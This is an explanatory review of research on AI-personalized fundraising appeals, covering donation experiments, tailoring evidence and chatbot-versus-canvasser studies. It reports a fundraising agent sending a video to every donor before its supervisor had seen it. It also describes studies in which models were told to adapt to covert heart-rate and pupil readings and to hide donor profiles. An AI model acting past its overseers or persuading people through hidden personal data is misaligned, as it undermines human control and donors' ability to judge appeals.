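# Personalized AI Persuasion in Charitable Giving, and Where Manipulation Begins

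## How charities ask for money and what AI changes

In personalized AI persuasion for charitable giving, a language model writes a separate appeal for each donor or asks for the gift in a conversation. A language model is an AI system that produces text and can converse. An appeal is any message or conversation that asks a person to give to a charity, such as a letter, email, phone call or website chat.

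Charities tried to fit their appeals to their donors long before language models existed, but a human fundraiser's time costs too much to spend on someone who gives $25 a year. A typical fundraiser handles 125 to 150 people, according to Karabin's *Cleveland State University utilizing AI to boost alumni/donor involvement* (2026). William & Mary, a university in Virginia, had more than 30,000 donors in one year but had a "meaningful interaction" with only 10,000 of them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025). A language model can write to every donor individually at little extra cost.

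It is hard to say precisely how widely charities have adopted AI. *84% of charities use AI but only 23% use it strategically* (Lake, 2026) takes its headline figures from a British survey. Only 118 people answered it, and people who answer a survey about AI may well be keener on it than their colleagues. In *Putting public trust at the heart of AI in fundraising* (October 2026), Winyard, policy director of the UK's Fundraising Regulator, says charities use AI for drafting, data analysis, image-making and automated replies to donors.

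### The steps of an appeal

A charity that wants money has to settle whom to ask, what to say, how much to ask for and how to follow up.

Choosing whom to ask matters because most people do not respond. In an essay for The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025), Allison Fine put email response rates below 1% and the share of first-time donors who give again at 19%. Fundraising software therefore uses each person's record to score how likely they are to give. *Gravyty launches predictive fundraising engine in Raise* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a score that combines more than two dozen signals, including how often and how recently a person has given and how they have engaged with the institution. This kind of scoring does not require a language model. *Balancing the Risks and Rewards of AI* (Hanson, 2025) reports that Andrea Britton, a fundraiser at Dickinson College whose list of prospects is nearly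 twice the size of her colleagues', uses AI to help decide whom to meet. However, the people most likely to give are often people who would have given anyway.

Charities can use language models for the next step, writing the appeal. In 2022, the University of South Carolina's annual-giving office was down to two full-time staff but still had to produce separate appeals for 22 parts of the university. Hanson reports that the office used ChatGPT to write its mail, email and most of its social media posts for its 2023 Giving Day. Staff described an audience to the model in general terms, such as an age range and a shared interest, and left out sex, race and wealth.

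An appeal can also ask for a specific amount. *Do Thank-You Calls Increase Charitable Giving?* (Samek and Longfield, 2019) describes renewal letters from American public television stations that typically asked for at least $35. Some donation pages now use machine learning to show each visitor a different suggested amount. Asking for too much may put off a small donor, while asking for too little loses money that a richer donor would have given.

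After a gift, a charity thanks the donor, reports what the money did, and eventually asks again. The Kansas State University Foundation uses marketing software to choose the hour at which each group of donors receives an email. The chief fundraiser at the College of Charleston dictates notes after each donor visit and has AI clean up the transcript. He told Hanson that this cuts the time he spends on the notes by 80%.

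Since 2024, some American universities have given much of this sequence to agents, software that contacts donors and chooses its own messages. *The A.I. That's Already Raising Money* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2024) describes the start of this shift, when a start-up called Givzey signed up 13 organizations, most of them universities. Donors had to opt in, and the organizations told them plainly that the fundraiser was not a real person. The University of Toledo's foundation also offered an opt-in when it introduced its agent (Gorny, 2025, *UToledo Foundation Embraces Innovation with AI Engagement Officer*).

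By August 2025, supervision had loosened in at least one place. The Illinois Institute of Technology runs an agent named Scarlet that texts and emails people who might make large gifts, aiming to pass them on to human staff. Its supervisor does not approve individual messages. She told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that she panicked briefly when she found that Scarlet had put together a year-end video and texted it to everyone on its list before she had seen it. The video contained only approved material, and she liked it. At Cleveland State University, Karabin writes, an agent named Ava adapts to what each person clicks on, so a graduate who opens a link about sports may next receive news of coaches and games.

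In September 2026, the anti-poverty charity Trussell received what it called the UK's first donation made entirely through an AI agent (Civil Society, *UK’s first donation made entirely through AI agent received by Trussell*, 2026). The system lets donors ask an AI assistant about the charity's work, choose an amount and give bank details for a regular payment, all in one chat.

### Terms for what an appeal does

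Targeting means choosing whom to ask, and tailoring, or personalization, means changing what an appeal says to fit what the charity knows or infers about the recipient. A charity can target without tailoring by sending the same letter to its thousand best prospects, or tailor without targeting by writing a different letter to every name in the phone book. Microtargeting combines the two for very small groups or single people. The distinction matters for evidence because when a microtargeted campaign raises a lot of money, the reason may be the list, the words or both. It also matters to the public, as YouGov's *Bots for good?* found that 59% of UK adults oppose AI-personalized donation appeals.

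Persuasion is any communication meant to change what a person believes or does. Every charity appeal is persuasion, and the term is not a criticism. Rational persuasion gives people true, relevant reasons they can weigh, such as what a £10 gift buys and how the charity knows this. A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute exactly where the boundary lies. An invented deadline is manipulative by almost any definition, but a true story about one hungry child, chosen because it makes readers cry, is much harder to classify.

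People have worried about this since AI fundraising began. Nathan Chappell, an executive at the data firm DonorSearch, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2024 that a bot with deep knowledge of human psychology would not know "the difference between asking someone for money and manipulating someone to give."

### How a donation experiment works

Cleveland State's results show why before-and-after figures are not enough to measure an AI agent's effect on giving. Of the 1,085 people on Ava's list, 11% were giving at the start and, Karabin reports, 20% were giving by June 2026. Ava may have caused this rise from about 119 givers to about 217. But the university's staff also follow up with people the agent has engaged, and other events during the year may also have affected giving. Nobody has published figures for similar graduates whom Ava did not contact, so the agent could be responsible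 for all, some or none of the rise.

An experiment provides the missing comparison. Researchers recruit participants, usually online, and pay them for their time plus a small bonus. A computer randomly assigns each person to a treated group, which receives the appeal, or a control group, which receives a neutral message or none. Everyone then decides how much of the bonus to give to a charity and keeps the rest. Because assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so any difference in giving beyond what chance would produce comes from the appeal.

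*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a good model of the design. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted with an AI that argued for donating, some with a professional fundraiser, and the control group with an AI about a neutral topic. Because the control group also chatted, the researchers can attribute the difference in donations to the persuasion rather than to the experience of chatting.

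Effects are in percentage points (pp) of the bonus. If the control group gives an average of 30p of each £1 and the treated group gives 45p, the absolute effect is 15pp, or 15p more per person. The relative effect is 50%, because 15p is half of the 30p given without the appeal. The relative effect depends heavily on the baseline. For example, a rise from 2p to 4p is a 100% increase but adds only 2p per person.

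An average also doesn't show how many people gave. A control group that gives 30p on average might consist of people who each gave 30p, or of 30% who gave the whole pound and 70% who gave nothing. An appeal can raise the average by persuading more people to give or by persuading existing givers to give more, and a charity that wants a long list of supporters will care which happened.

Some older data lack a baseline. *PersuasionForGood*, which *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) reanalyzes, is a collection of 1,017 online dialogues in which people try to persuade others to give part of their task earnings to Save the Children. The collection can show which tactics are associated with larger gifts, but not how much people would have given if nobody had asked, because every dialogue includes a persuader.

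Small experiments can also miss modest effects. Dadic and colleagues (2025), in *Donations in the digital age*, planned an experiment at the University of Bern that compares giving through a web form, a chatbot and a live human chat. They calculated that they need about 184 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual gifts vary around the average. If it is 40p for gifts out of £1, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations is 12p. Detecting a 5p difference would take roughly 1,000 people in each group.

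### Opinions, intentions and gifts

Asking people what they think of a charity is cheaper than giving them money to donate, and much research on AI persuasion measures only opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, that tested whether effects on opinion predict effects on action. AI models argued for real petitions, and the researchers measured both support for the petition and whether people signed it. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type. How much a combination changed opinions barely predicted how many signatures it produced, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18.

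With only fifteen and eight data points, the test could have missed a moderate correlation, and it concerned signatures rather than donations. But a second result also suggests that opinion and action don't move together. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while action rose mainly among existing supporters, the group fundraisers mostly write to. The first experiment also measured giving. The AI conversations raised donations to the organizations behind the petitions by 4.9 percentage points of the bonus, an increase that could not have been predicted from the opinion scores.

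Intentions are closer to behavior than opinions are, but they also mislead. *Individual Determinants of Hypothetical Bias in Charitable Giving* reports a survey experiment in which 1,650 Americans read about a fictional charity that ran refugee camps. They tended to be more generous when asked about a hypothetical future donation than about an immediate real one, a difference economists call hypothetical bias. If treated and control groups both overstate their giving by 20p, the comparison between them is still accurate. It misleads when an appeal raises what people promise without raising what they pay, so it helps to check whether any money changed hands. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a chatbot study, each participant decided what to do with a virtual €10, so a generous answer apparently cost nothing.

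Researchers also use clicks and completed chats as stand-ins for donations. George Mason University describes a field experiment in which a chatbot talked to people on Facebook Messenger for a women's health organization in Minneapolis. The researchers counted finished conversations because the link to the contact and donation form came only at the end. A finished conversation gave the organization a chance to ask for a gift, but it didn't show that the person gave one.

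### A study bonus and a donor's own money

Even a real gift from a study bonus differs from an ordinary donation. The participant received the money minutes ago, had no plans for it, and can give it away with one click and no bank card. The researchers have also paid for the participant's attention, which a charity has to win. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the engagement in their petition experiments may be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. The sums are tiny, too. Hackenburg and colleagues call their own £1 decision low-stakes and say results may differ for large or recurring donations.

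Researchers can make experimental donations somewhat more like real ones. Dadic and colleagues have participants first earn their money by counting zeros, on the reasonable guess that people are less willing to give away money they earned than money they were handed. But researchers can observe people giving their own money only in a field experiment, where a charity randomizes its real appeals.

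Fundraising experts have badly mispredicted results in the field. In a study by Samek and Longfield, 67 public television stations and a national non-profit randomly assigned nearly 600,000 donors to receive a thank-you call or no call. Fundraising professionals predicted that the calls would raise the share who gave again by about 80%, or some 24 percentage points from a baseline near 30%. The effect was zero, with a margin of error below one point. Donors who responded warmly to the call gave again more often than those who did not, so a charity that looked only at its friendliest conversations would have concluded that calling works.

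In *No Substitute for the Real Thing*, Goswami and Urminsky tested an appeal that credited donors with the matching money their gifts would unlock. Past donors to a non-profit responded significantly worse to this message, although standard theory and expert opinion had both favored it. A second field experiment gave the same result.

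## How an appeal is tailored to a donor, and how much that raises giving

To tailor an appeal, a charity collects data about a donor, summarizes it in a profile, and gives the profile to a language model with an instruction. The model writes one or more drafts, and the charity chooses which to send. A mistake at any of these steps can make the appeal worse than the standard one.

### From donor data to a finished text

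The simplest data are demographic, such as age and sex. A charity also has a record of what each donor gave and when, and it may have asked donors about their values. It can only infer other traits. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) lists Facebook likes, social media posts, profile pictures and card spending among the data from which software can estimate someone's personality. Such estimates contain errors, and even good data go out of date. When Matz and colleagues repeated a personality questionnaire after six to nine months, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88 on average, close to the perfect correlation of 1.

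A charity's most useful data are probably its gift records, but none of the experiments described below gave a model anyone's giving history. Most of the participants were recruited online, and the researchers knew only their answers to a short survey.

The profile is a short description of the donor. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) sorted people into 24 profiles by combining three age bands, two sexes, left or right politics, and religious or not. A more detailed profile does not always help. Matz and colleagues first gave ChatGPT a person's whole personality, but it wrote a separate sentence for each trait instead of one coherent ad, so they used only the trait on which each person was furthest from average. Someone at the 40th percentile for openness, the 70th for extraversion and the 15th for conscientiousness would get an ad for people low in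 conscientiousness, because 15 is furthest from 50.

A system can also add to a donor's profile over repeated conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) tests assistants that learn about a user from a survey and others that learn from earlier chats. *MERIT* (2026), a design for selling insurance through dialogue, records how persuadable each simulated customer is, which kinds of argument have worked and which points the customer has conceded. A charity with such a record would know which arguments had overcome a donor's resistance before.

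Caffier and colleagues instructed the model to write a persuasive post of at most 280 characters, with a clear call to donate and no false claims. For the tailored version, they also told it to fit its tone, language and message to the profile. Researchers often tell the model not to reveal the profile, too. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-4 people's demographics and political views but told it not to mention them. Readers of such a message can judge its argument but can't know why the model chose it for them.

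The text itself can change in several ways. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) asked three models to turn newspaper articles into ads for men, women, young adults and older adults. The models sometimes changed the style, for instance by writing informally for young adults. They also sometimes added themes that were not in the article, such as nostalgia for older adults, or chose which of the article's details to emphasize. An ad for a hiking article, for example, might stress endurance for men and scenery for women.

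The difference between adding themes and only selecting them matters to charities because donors expect an appeal to describe the charity's actual work. El Fraihi and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to grade the ads. Ads with added themes averaged 3.26 out of 5 for faithfulness to the article, while ads that only selected from it averaged 3.77. GPT-4o rated the two kinds about equally persuasive, so a charity may lose little persuasiveness by telling the model that writes its appeals to use only the facts it is given.

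Because models write cheaply, a charity can generate many versions of an appeal and pick one. El Fraihi and colleagues generated 780 ads, ranked them mainly by GPT-4o's ratings of their persuasiveness, and checked the top-ranked ads by hand. A charity could instead send different versions to random samples of its donors and keep whichever raises the most from each kind of donor. That takes longer, but it relies on actual gifts instead of a model's prediction of what persuades people.

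### What tailoring is worth

Suppose a charity knew how much every message would raise from every donor. It could send each donor the message that works best on that donor. But it could also send everyone the message that raises the most on average, so tailoring is worth only the difference between the two:

value of tailoring = (average over donors of the best message for each) − (average effect of the single best message for all)

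In symbols, let e(i, m) be the extra money that message m raises from donor i:

V = average over i of [max over m of e(i, m)] − max over m of [average over i of e(i, m)]

V, the value of tailoring, is never negative, but it is zero whenever the same message works best on every donor, even if some donors are far more generous than others.

Take an invented charity with two types of donor and two messages. The table shows how much each message raises per donor.

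| | Type 1 (60% of donors) | Type 2 (40% of donors) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 10p | 4p | 7.6p |
| Message B | 5p | 9p | 6.6p |
| Best message for each | 10p | 9p | 9.6p |

If every donor gets the same message, message A yields the most, at 7.6p per donor. Perfect tailoring, which sends A to type 1 donors and B to type 2 donors, yields 9.6p, a gain of 2p per donor.

No charity can sort its donors perfectly, so suppose it guesses each donor's type correctly with probability q. A type 1 donor then yields 10q + 5(1 − q), or 5 + 5q, on average, and a type 2 donor yields 9q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 5q. Weighting these by 60% and 40% gives 4.6 + 5q, which exceeds the 7.6p from sending everyone A only when q is above 0.6. If the charity guesses right 55% of the time, which is better than a coin toss, tailoring yields 7.35p, less than sending everyone A.

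The threshold is 0.6 because type 1 donors are more common. Below that, most of the people the charity labels type 2 are really type 1, and B is the wrong message for them. At q = 0.6, exactly half of the people labeled type 2 are type 2, since 24% of all donors are type 2s with the correct label and another 24% are type 1s with the wrong one.

A better generic message makes tailoring harder to justify. If a message C raised 9p from both types of donor, perfect tailoring would still yield 9.6p, only 0.6p more per donor than sending everyone C. Sorting donors between A and B would raise more than C only if over 88% of the guesses were right. The charity must also pay to collect and check the data, and it may lose goodwill among the many people who dislike AI-personalized appeals.

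### An experiment with real donations

Caffier and colleagues tested tailored appeals in two online experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six short posts laid out like tweets, each for a different real cancer charity. Participants could keep a $0.10 bonus or divide it among the charities. The researchers did not tell them who had written the posts or that some were tailored.

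Each participant saw six posts, three written by humans and three by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was tailored to the participant's profile and one was tailored to the opposite profile. Caffier and colleagues call the last kind false personalization. An older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, would see posts meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

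The two experiments used the same posts from the model but different human writers. In the first, 16 students with training in behavioral science wrote for all 24 profiles. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote for people like themselves, with a $10 prize for each of the ten posts that raised the most.

In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched posts did worst. Among people who gave anything, tailored posts received 3.8 percentage points more of the donated money than mismatched ones. In the second experiment, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and about the same, 11.0%, for mismatched ones. Tailored posts raised 23% more than generic ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

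Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better the second time because the writers were addressing people like themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model's posts had not changed and their results improved too. For the model's posts alone, the p-value for the difference between tailored and generic text was 0.77 in the first experiment and 0.059 in the second. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if tailoring had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-value for the human posts alone was not below 0.05 either. The second experiment's gain is clear only when the human and model posts are analyzed together, so the evidence for a charity that plans to use a model is one null result and one borderline result.

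It is also unclear whether the gain was new money. Each participant saw every kind of post and had only ten cents to give across all six. An extra cent for a tailored post might have been money the participant would otherwise have kept, or money that would have gone to another charity on the page. The charity may benefit either way, but tailoring doesn't raise more for cancer research if it only moves money between cancer charities.

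Whether the model or a person wrote the post affected giving more consistently than whether the post was tailored. The model's posts received 14.2% of the bonus the first time and 13.3% the second, compared with 12.7% and 10.5% for the human posts. None of the human writers was a professional fundraiser, though, so outperforming them is a fairly low standard.

The mismatch in these experiments was close to the worst possible, since the post was wrong about sex, politics, religion and usually age. A single wrong birth date would probably do less harm. Even so, Caffier and colleagues advise charities that doubt their data to send generic text, and the invented charity with q below 0.6 should do the same.

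### Tests on products, opinions and live ads

Matz and colleagues tested tailoring in product ads and political messages rather than donation appeals. They used GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT, both long out of date, to write messages for people with particular personalities and values. Across seven studies with 1,788 people, 20 of the 33 tailoring effects they tested were statistically significant.

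Most of these studies compared matched messages with mismatched ones, such as an iPhone ad for extraverts with one for introverts. This makes tailoring look more valuable than it is. In the invented example, a matched message beats a mismatched one by 5p, but tailoring beats sending everyone the best single message by only 2p.

Only the last of the seven studies compared tailored ads with generic ones. People who saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic ad, but the difference for Nike sneakers was not significant. Participants did not actually buy the trip or the sneakers. In an earlier study, participants said how much they would donate to politicians who argued for climate action, and the matching effect was about $2 on a scale up to $100.

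In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate political and social questions online with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's sex, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than human opponents without it 64.4% of the time.

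That figure compares a model that has personal data with humans who do not, so it includes the model's general skill at arguing, although it has been widely read as a measure of what the data add. Measuring the effect of tailoring alone means comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a significant advantage for the version with the data, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. In the corrected estimate, the data raised the odds of greater agreement by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment was too small to show whether tailoring had no effect or a large one.

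In a larger test, Argyle and colleagues recruited 1,862 Americans for an experiment on immigration and 1,819 for one on how schools handle controversial topics. GPT-4 wrote some participants a single generic message arguing against their view, and others a message tailored to their demographics and opinions. Both kinds moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear difference between them. The researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they could have missed a 1-point gain from tailoring, which would still be worthwhile given how small the overall effect was.

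In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) warn against drawing broad conclusions from their finding that demographic tailoring did not make political messages more persuasive. They note that they tested one model with one kind of prompt, and that a later model might do better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a much larger study of political chatbots, found only a small effect of personalization.

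El Fraihi and colleagues ran tailored ads on the platforms of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The ads promoted a travel article to four British audiences: women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 and over. Each audience got five versions: an image without text, a generic ad and three tailored ads. The researchers spent €20 a day on each version for three days and counted likes, shares, comments and saves.

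Tailoring produced no significant overall gain in engagement. Among people aged 55 and over, the ad that imitated an older person's style lowered engagement to 14%, compared with 19% for the generic ad. Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, so the test could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

Engagement figures from Meta's testing tool reflect both the wording and the choice of audience, so the tool also falls short of a true experiment. It splits the audience into separate groups, but within each group Meta's software still picks the people it predicts will respond.

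In a further test, El Fraihi and colleagues gave Meta no instructions about whom to reach and found that the wording alone changed the audience. Men made up 62.7% of the people who saw the image without text, but only 54.4% of those who saw an ad in a style meant for women. So a charity that tailors an ad on a platform like this is also targeting it, even if unintentionally. Tailoring an ad to older donors could even reduce their share of the audience. People aged 55 and over made up 14% of the audience for the image alone, but about 8% for ads that addressed older people in their style or themes.

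### Why the results disagree

The strength of the generic message probably explains much of the disagreement. Matz and colleagues generated their generic travel ad with the prompt "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome." Argyle and colleagues told the model to act as a persuasion expert and work through a series of steps, so their generic message left less room for improvement, like message C in the invented example. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people, found that even an untailored AI assistant was more persuasive than an expert. It recommends that every such experiment include an untailored assistant.

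General persuasion techniques may also do more than tailoring. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) compared ads by language models with ads by human experts. When both tailored their ads to a personality trait, people preferred the model's version 51.1% of the time, a tie. When both used general techniques, such as citing an authority, people preferred the model's version 59.1% of the time. The study did not compare tailored ads directly with general ones, so its results only hint that general techniques work better. They fit Caffier and colleagues' finding that the model's posts did better than human posts whether or not they were tailored.

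The data about the donor also matter. Age, sex and politics may be poor clues to which message will work on someone, and q is then low however well the model writes. Facts that bear on the decision itself may be better clues. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three similar stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then rank them again. For some participants, the AI kept the same evidence and recommendation but framed its arguments around their demographics and values. This raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and doubled the odds of moving further toward the AI's choice. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

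Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose stocks with no obvious favorite, so participants may have been easy to sway. Caffier and colleagues' participants likewise chose among six similar cancer charities. Tailoring may affect which of several similar charities people choose more than whether they give at all, but no experiment has yet tested this directly.

Results also depend on whether researchers measure ratings or behavior. In their most careful study, Matz and colleagues showed each person only one ad for a given product or cause. Matching raised the ratings but had no significant effect on what people said they would pay. El Fraihi and colleagues ran ads on Meta and then surveyed 800 people about them. Men, women and young adults preferred the generic version, though it had done no better than the others on Meta. Older adults thought their peers would like the ad in an older person's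 style, which had reduced engagement.

Tailoring can also influence people without improving their ratings. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants moved toward the tailored AI's choice but didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or more correct. A charity that tests its appeals by asking donors which they like could therefore reject one that works or adopt one that doesn't.

For now, a charity that already sends a good generic appeal will probably gain little by tailoring it to a donor's age, sex, politics and religion. The best result with real donations is a 23% gain on sums of about a cent, and the same researchers found no gain in their first test. Tailoring the appeal to donors' gift histories and stated reasons for giving could well work better. A charity could test this by sending tailored appeals to a random half of its donors and its best generic appeal to the rest.

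### Adapting to signals the person did not know about

In most of the experiments above, the researchers fixed the profile before the person read a message or began a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried tailoring that changes from moment to moment. They gave 24 people virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held on an everyday topic such as education or the cost of living.

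In two of the four conversations, the model received figures on the person's heart rate and pupils after every turn. It was told to infer the person's state, choose a tone to suit it, and never mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the figures nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they could not tell the difference. They learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

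Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Over all four conversations, the signals were associated with an extra shift in opinion of 0.57 points toward the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale. People moved toward the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and in 12 of 46 without them.

These estimates are rough because the experiment had 24 participants, and the confidence interval for the opinion shift runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points. The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot could tell how anyone felt. The extra instructions might have made it more persuasive even if the figures had been random, which Wei and colleagues did not test. They did find that about 68% of its replies contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it didn't. It may have been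 more persuasive because it asked fewer questions and made more assertions.

After participants learned about the sensing, the gap in their ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. The researchers found no sign that the gap in opinion change also shrank. This might mean people can come to distrust a persuader and still be persuaded by it. But the disclosure always came halfway through the session, so fatigue or practice could also have affected the ratings. One participant who knew about the sensing said of the chat, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

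Wei and colleagues measured only opinions and did not ask anyone for money. Few charities could get physiological signals from donors today, but watches and earbuds already record heart rate, and a fundraising agent that talks to donors through a phone might one day have access to such data.

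## What a conversation with an AI adds

Someone writing an appeal has to guess what will trouble the reader. If a donor suspects a charity of overpaying its managers, a letter about vaccines won't address that suspicion. A chatbot can wait until the donor brings it up, supply the figures, and drop a line of argument that isn't working. It can also ask why someone gave last time and build on the answer, which lets it tailor an appeal without a profile of the donor.

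Conversations also differ from letters in simpler ways. They usually take longer and contain more words, the donor has to think of replies, and a direct question at the end is harder to ignore than a donation slip. Any of these differences might raise giving even if the model told everyone the same things. Researchers who compare a chat with a letter measure all these effects together.

### The Against Malaria Foundation experiment

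In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, White, Allen and colleagues (2025) had about 1,950 Americans divide $1 between their favorite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets and is reputed to be one of the world's most effective charities. Some participants then talked with a language model that argued for the foundation. Others read a fixed message that a model had written, and a control group had a conversation without persuasion. Afterward, everyone divided the dollar again.

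People who had the conversation gave the foundation about 46% more than the control group, and people who read the message gave about 29% more. The message's effect was therefore more than 60% as large as the conversation's, and people who had the conversation gave about 13% more than people who only read the message. For example, if the control group gave the foundation 30 cents of each dollar, the message group would give about 39 cents and the conversation group about 44.

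The whole dollar went to one charity or the other, so every extra cent the foundation received would otherwise have gone to the participant's favorite charity. That result is still useful to anyone who wants donations to do more good per dollar, which was the researchers' aim. But it provides little evidence about whether a chatbot can persuade people to give money they would otherwise keep.

The title of the 2025 paper credits personalization. *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, evidently a later account of the same experiment, describes the persuasion as evidence-based and calls the conversation simply a dialogue. The newer wording is safer. The researchers assigned people at random, so they can conclude that a conversation worked better than a message, but not how much of the difference came from tailoring the argument to the person and how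 much from the extra time, the extra facts or the effort of replying.

Separating the effect of tailoring from the effect of interaction would take more groups. Some participants could answer a few questions about why they give and then read a message tailored to their answers, with no conversation. Others could talk to a model that answers factual questions from a fixed brief and ignores whatever else they reveal. A simpler test would show people the transcript of a stranger's conversation, which has the same length and facts but answers someone else's objections. If the transcript raised as much money as the live chat, adapting to the donor could not be adding much.

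### Claude against professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues let participants keep whatever they did not give to Save the Children, so their experiment could detect new giving. Of the 2,888 participants, 1,528 chatted with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 with a professional canvasser, and 341 with an AI about a neutral topic. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour, and the most successful could win up to £1,000 more.

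People who chatted with Claude gave 21.3 percentage points more of their £1 bonus than the control group, while canvassers raised giving by 6.6 points. The 14.7-point gap between Claude and the canvassers has a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The canvassers' effect is less certain, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 11.6 points.

Most of Claude's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 points higher with Claude than with the canvassers. Since nobody could give more than £1, the extra givers can account for at most 6p of the 14.7p gap in the average donation per person. The rest must come from larger gifts, and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 points higher with Claude. A charity that mainly wants more donors would gain less from the AI than the 14.7p gap suggests.

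The format also favored the AI. Canvassers talk to people for a living, but here they had to type. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, so canvassers could not paste in prepared answers. They could not start typing until the other person had replied. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The result is strong evidence about fundraising by text chat, but much weaker evidence about fundraising on a doorstep.

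In their account of the experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues mention no donor profile for personalizing Claude's appeals. They asked participants beforehand about their age, politics, support for the charity and willingness to give, and used the answers to make their statistical estimates more precise. They describe Claude's instructions as a single strategy of giving impact information, or concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children achieves. Claude could adapt to what people typed, but it does not seem to have used the kind of profile charities use to tailor written appeals.

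After the chat, participants answered 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, two for each of seven possible mechanisms. They rated Claude above the canvassers on all 14. Its largest leads were on helping people form a definite plan to act, at 15 points out of 100, and on leading them through a series of growing commitments, at 12.6 points. Its lead on impact information was smaller, at 10.3 points. So Claude may have done more than its instructions asked. The researchers offer another explanation, that people who feel convinced tend to rate their partner highly on everything. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic.

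In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants back, gave them a new £1 bonus, and again asked how much they wanted to give to Save the Children. This time nobody tried to persuade them. Neither Claude's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable. Claude's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 points to 1.4 (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0).

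The original gifts still count, but fundraisers raise much of their money from people who give year after year, and a ten-minute chat apparently did not turn many participants into regular donors. A second conversation might have worked as well as the first. The researchers did not test this, and they suggest studying repeated conversations in future work.

AI's effect on opinions also faded, though not completely. In three other experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models and people argue for positions on British policy. Among participants who returned five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

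### Facts about the problem and facts about the gift

The success of impact information seems odd given the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found almost no relation between how much AI conversations changed people's opinions and how much they changed behavior. In these experiments, information was the most effective way to change opinions but one of the least effective ways to get people to act.

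The conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition, with their own name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, where participants received bonuses of 50p to £4, the conversations also raised donations to the organizations behind the petitions by 4.9 points, or about 8p on average. The average increase was about 12p when the bonus was £2 or £4.

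In percentage points, that is less than a quarter of Claude's effect for Save the Children. One likely reason is that the models in the petition experiments had instructions to win signatures, and the request for money came after the conversation. The charities, the bonuses and most of the models also differed, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from asking for the money directly.

The first petition experiment tested effort by letting participants click a button up to 100 times, with each click earning the petition's sponsor 3p. The persuasive conversations produced 2.3 extra clicks, worth about 7p, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty sponsored by Save the Children. At the end, participants could switch the money they had raised to GiveWell, which recommends the charities it finds most cost-effective. Those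 who had had a persuasive conversation were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money with the petition's sponsor.

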